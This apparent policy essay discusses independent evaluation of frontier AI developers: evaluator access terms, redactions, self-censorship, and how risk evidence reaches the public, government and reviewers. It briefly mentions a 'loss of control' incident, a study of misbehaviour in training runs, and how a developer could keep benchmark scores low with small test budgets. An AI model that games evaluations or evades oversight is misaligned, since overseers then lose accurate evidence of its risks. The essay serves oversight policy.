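In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. Anthropic replied that the sources' description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with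 before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which can amount to a veto if the company decides what is confidential.

OpenAI's own programme, announced on November 16, gives less access. Mowshowitz sets out the terms for its four assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce will review alignment tests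 for six weeks and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said those conversations matter because staff tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

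OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. They may also reveal something about ability, but none measures how fast OpenAI's internal models are improving, which METR did measure at Anthropic. This narrow focus is a bigger limitation than the missing Slack access for judging whether AI has improved more than its benchmark scores show.

In June 2025, METR went further and proposed that developers share information about training and about the abilities of internal models, including ones they never release. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* describes METR's options for sensitive material, which include sharing it only with government, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. In October 2026, METR added conditions for assessments inside companies: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness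 about redactions and limits on access. It has since made a proposal for informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgments. They could also tell which evaluators are good, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. She says METR's report on the Hugging Face attack fell short of this ideal because it described the methods but left out the prompts and code.

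### Objections to publishing more

Anthropic's worry that publication helps competitors go faster hardly applies to the checklist, because a rival learns almost nothing useful from the number of attempts or the token limit in a test. Cotra sees a benefit in competitors reading each other's reports, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult for companies, and publication is the main way they learn about each other's safety work. This reasoning supports publishing how a company monitors its models, but not how it trains them.

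Trade secrets can leak through evaluators too. The companies have discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure seems reasonable, but the first would discourage employees from speaking freely. METR (2026) describes its existing security measures, which include automated alerts that escalate if nobody resolves them within 12 hours and at least one security audit a year. Its *Updates* page discloses two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but its staff will be more attractive targets now that they have access to Anthropic's systems.

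Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also censor themselves, and METR has been unusually open about this. For its risk report on four companies in early 2026, METR let companies withdraw without public notice and pushed back only on fairly important redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings but admitted that fear of deterring companies from inviting evaluators had affected their choices.

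The pressure would be greater on an evaluator that wanted to sell the company something else, or to sell itself. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A public body could reduce the pressure by assigning evaluators to companies, as long as there are enough of them. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

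More reporting can also make the important facts harder to find. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. A journalist with one afternoon to read a long system card is even more likely to miss something important. This is a good reason to put the checklist on the first page, in the same order every time, and the details in an appendix, so that readers can easily spot a blank entry for "budget".

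METR also warned that its own proposal could lead developers to avoid looking for results they would have to publish. As with capability thresholds, a developer could keep a score low by using a small test budget. This is harder if developers must report results at more than one budget, or if an outside evaluator can rerun the test.

### What to tell the public, the government and reviewers

Publishing a claim lets the most people check it, including academics and rival companies with an interest in finding mistakes. Developers can publish the whole checklist for released models, because competitors gain little from it. They should not publish instructions for getting dangerous help out of a model, or anything that explains how a company speeds up its research.

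Confidential reports to government can include that information. Governments can also demand missing data or go to court, which reviewers can't do. In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the public can't tell whether officials have read or understood a confidential report. An agency that receives quarterly risk summaries needs staff who would notice a missing token limit.

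Independent reviewers can examine confidential evidence and explain publicly how far it supports a company's claims. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from summer 2025, METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. If a review also lists what the company redacted or refused to share, readers have some idea of how much to trust the result, though this is still weaker than evidence they can check themselves. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes experts who think the companies are setting the terms of their own oversight, and independent review can't fully resolve that complaint while access depends on a company's consent. Any of the federal proposals could give reviewers a legal right to access. The White House accord that the companies signed in September commits them to independent evaluation but doesn't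 specify how it should work.

The three channels work best together. Suppose a company's best public model scores 45% on a secret set of research tasks and a new internal model scores 72%. Within a month, the company could tell the public that an internal model is ahead by more than 20 points, and disclose the budget and scaffold but no training details. Waiting three months would be much worse, because at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the delay would hide about six months of progress at the old rate. The government would get the full results, the computing power used in training and an account of what the model does inside the company. A reviewer would read the transcripts and rerun some of the tasks. If she found that the model had seen half of the full task set in training, and had scored 94% on that half and 50% on the rest, she could publish that too. The lead would then shrink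 from 27 points to about five, assuming the older model did equally well on both halves.
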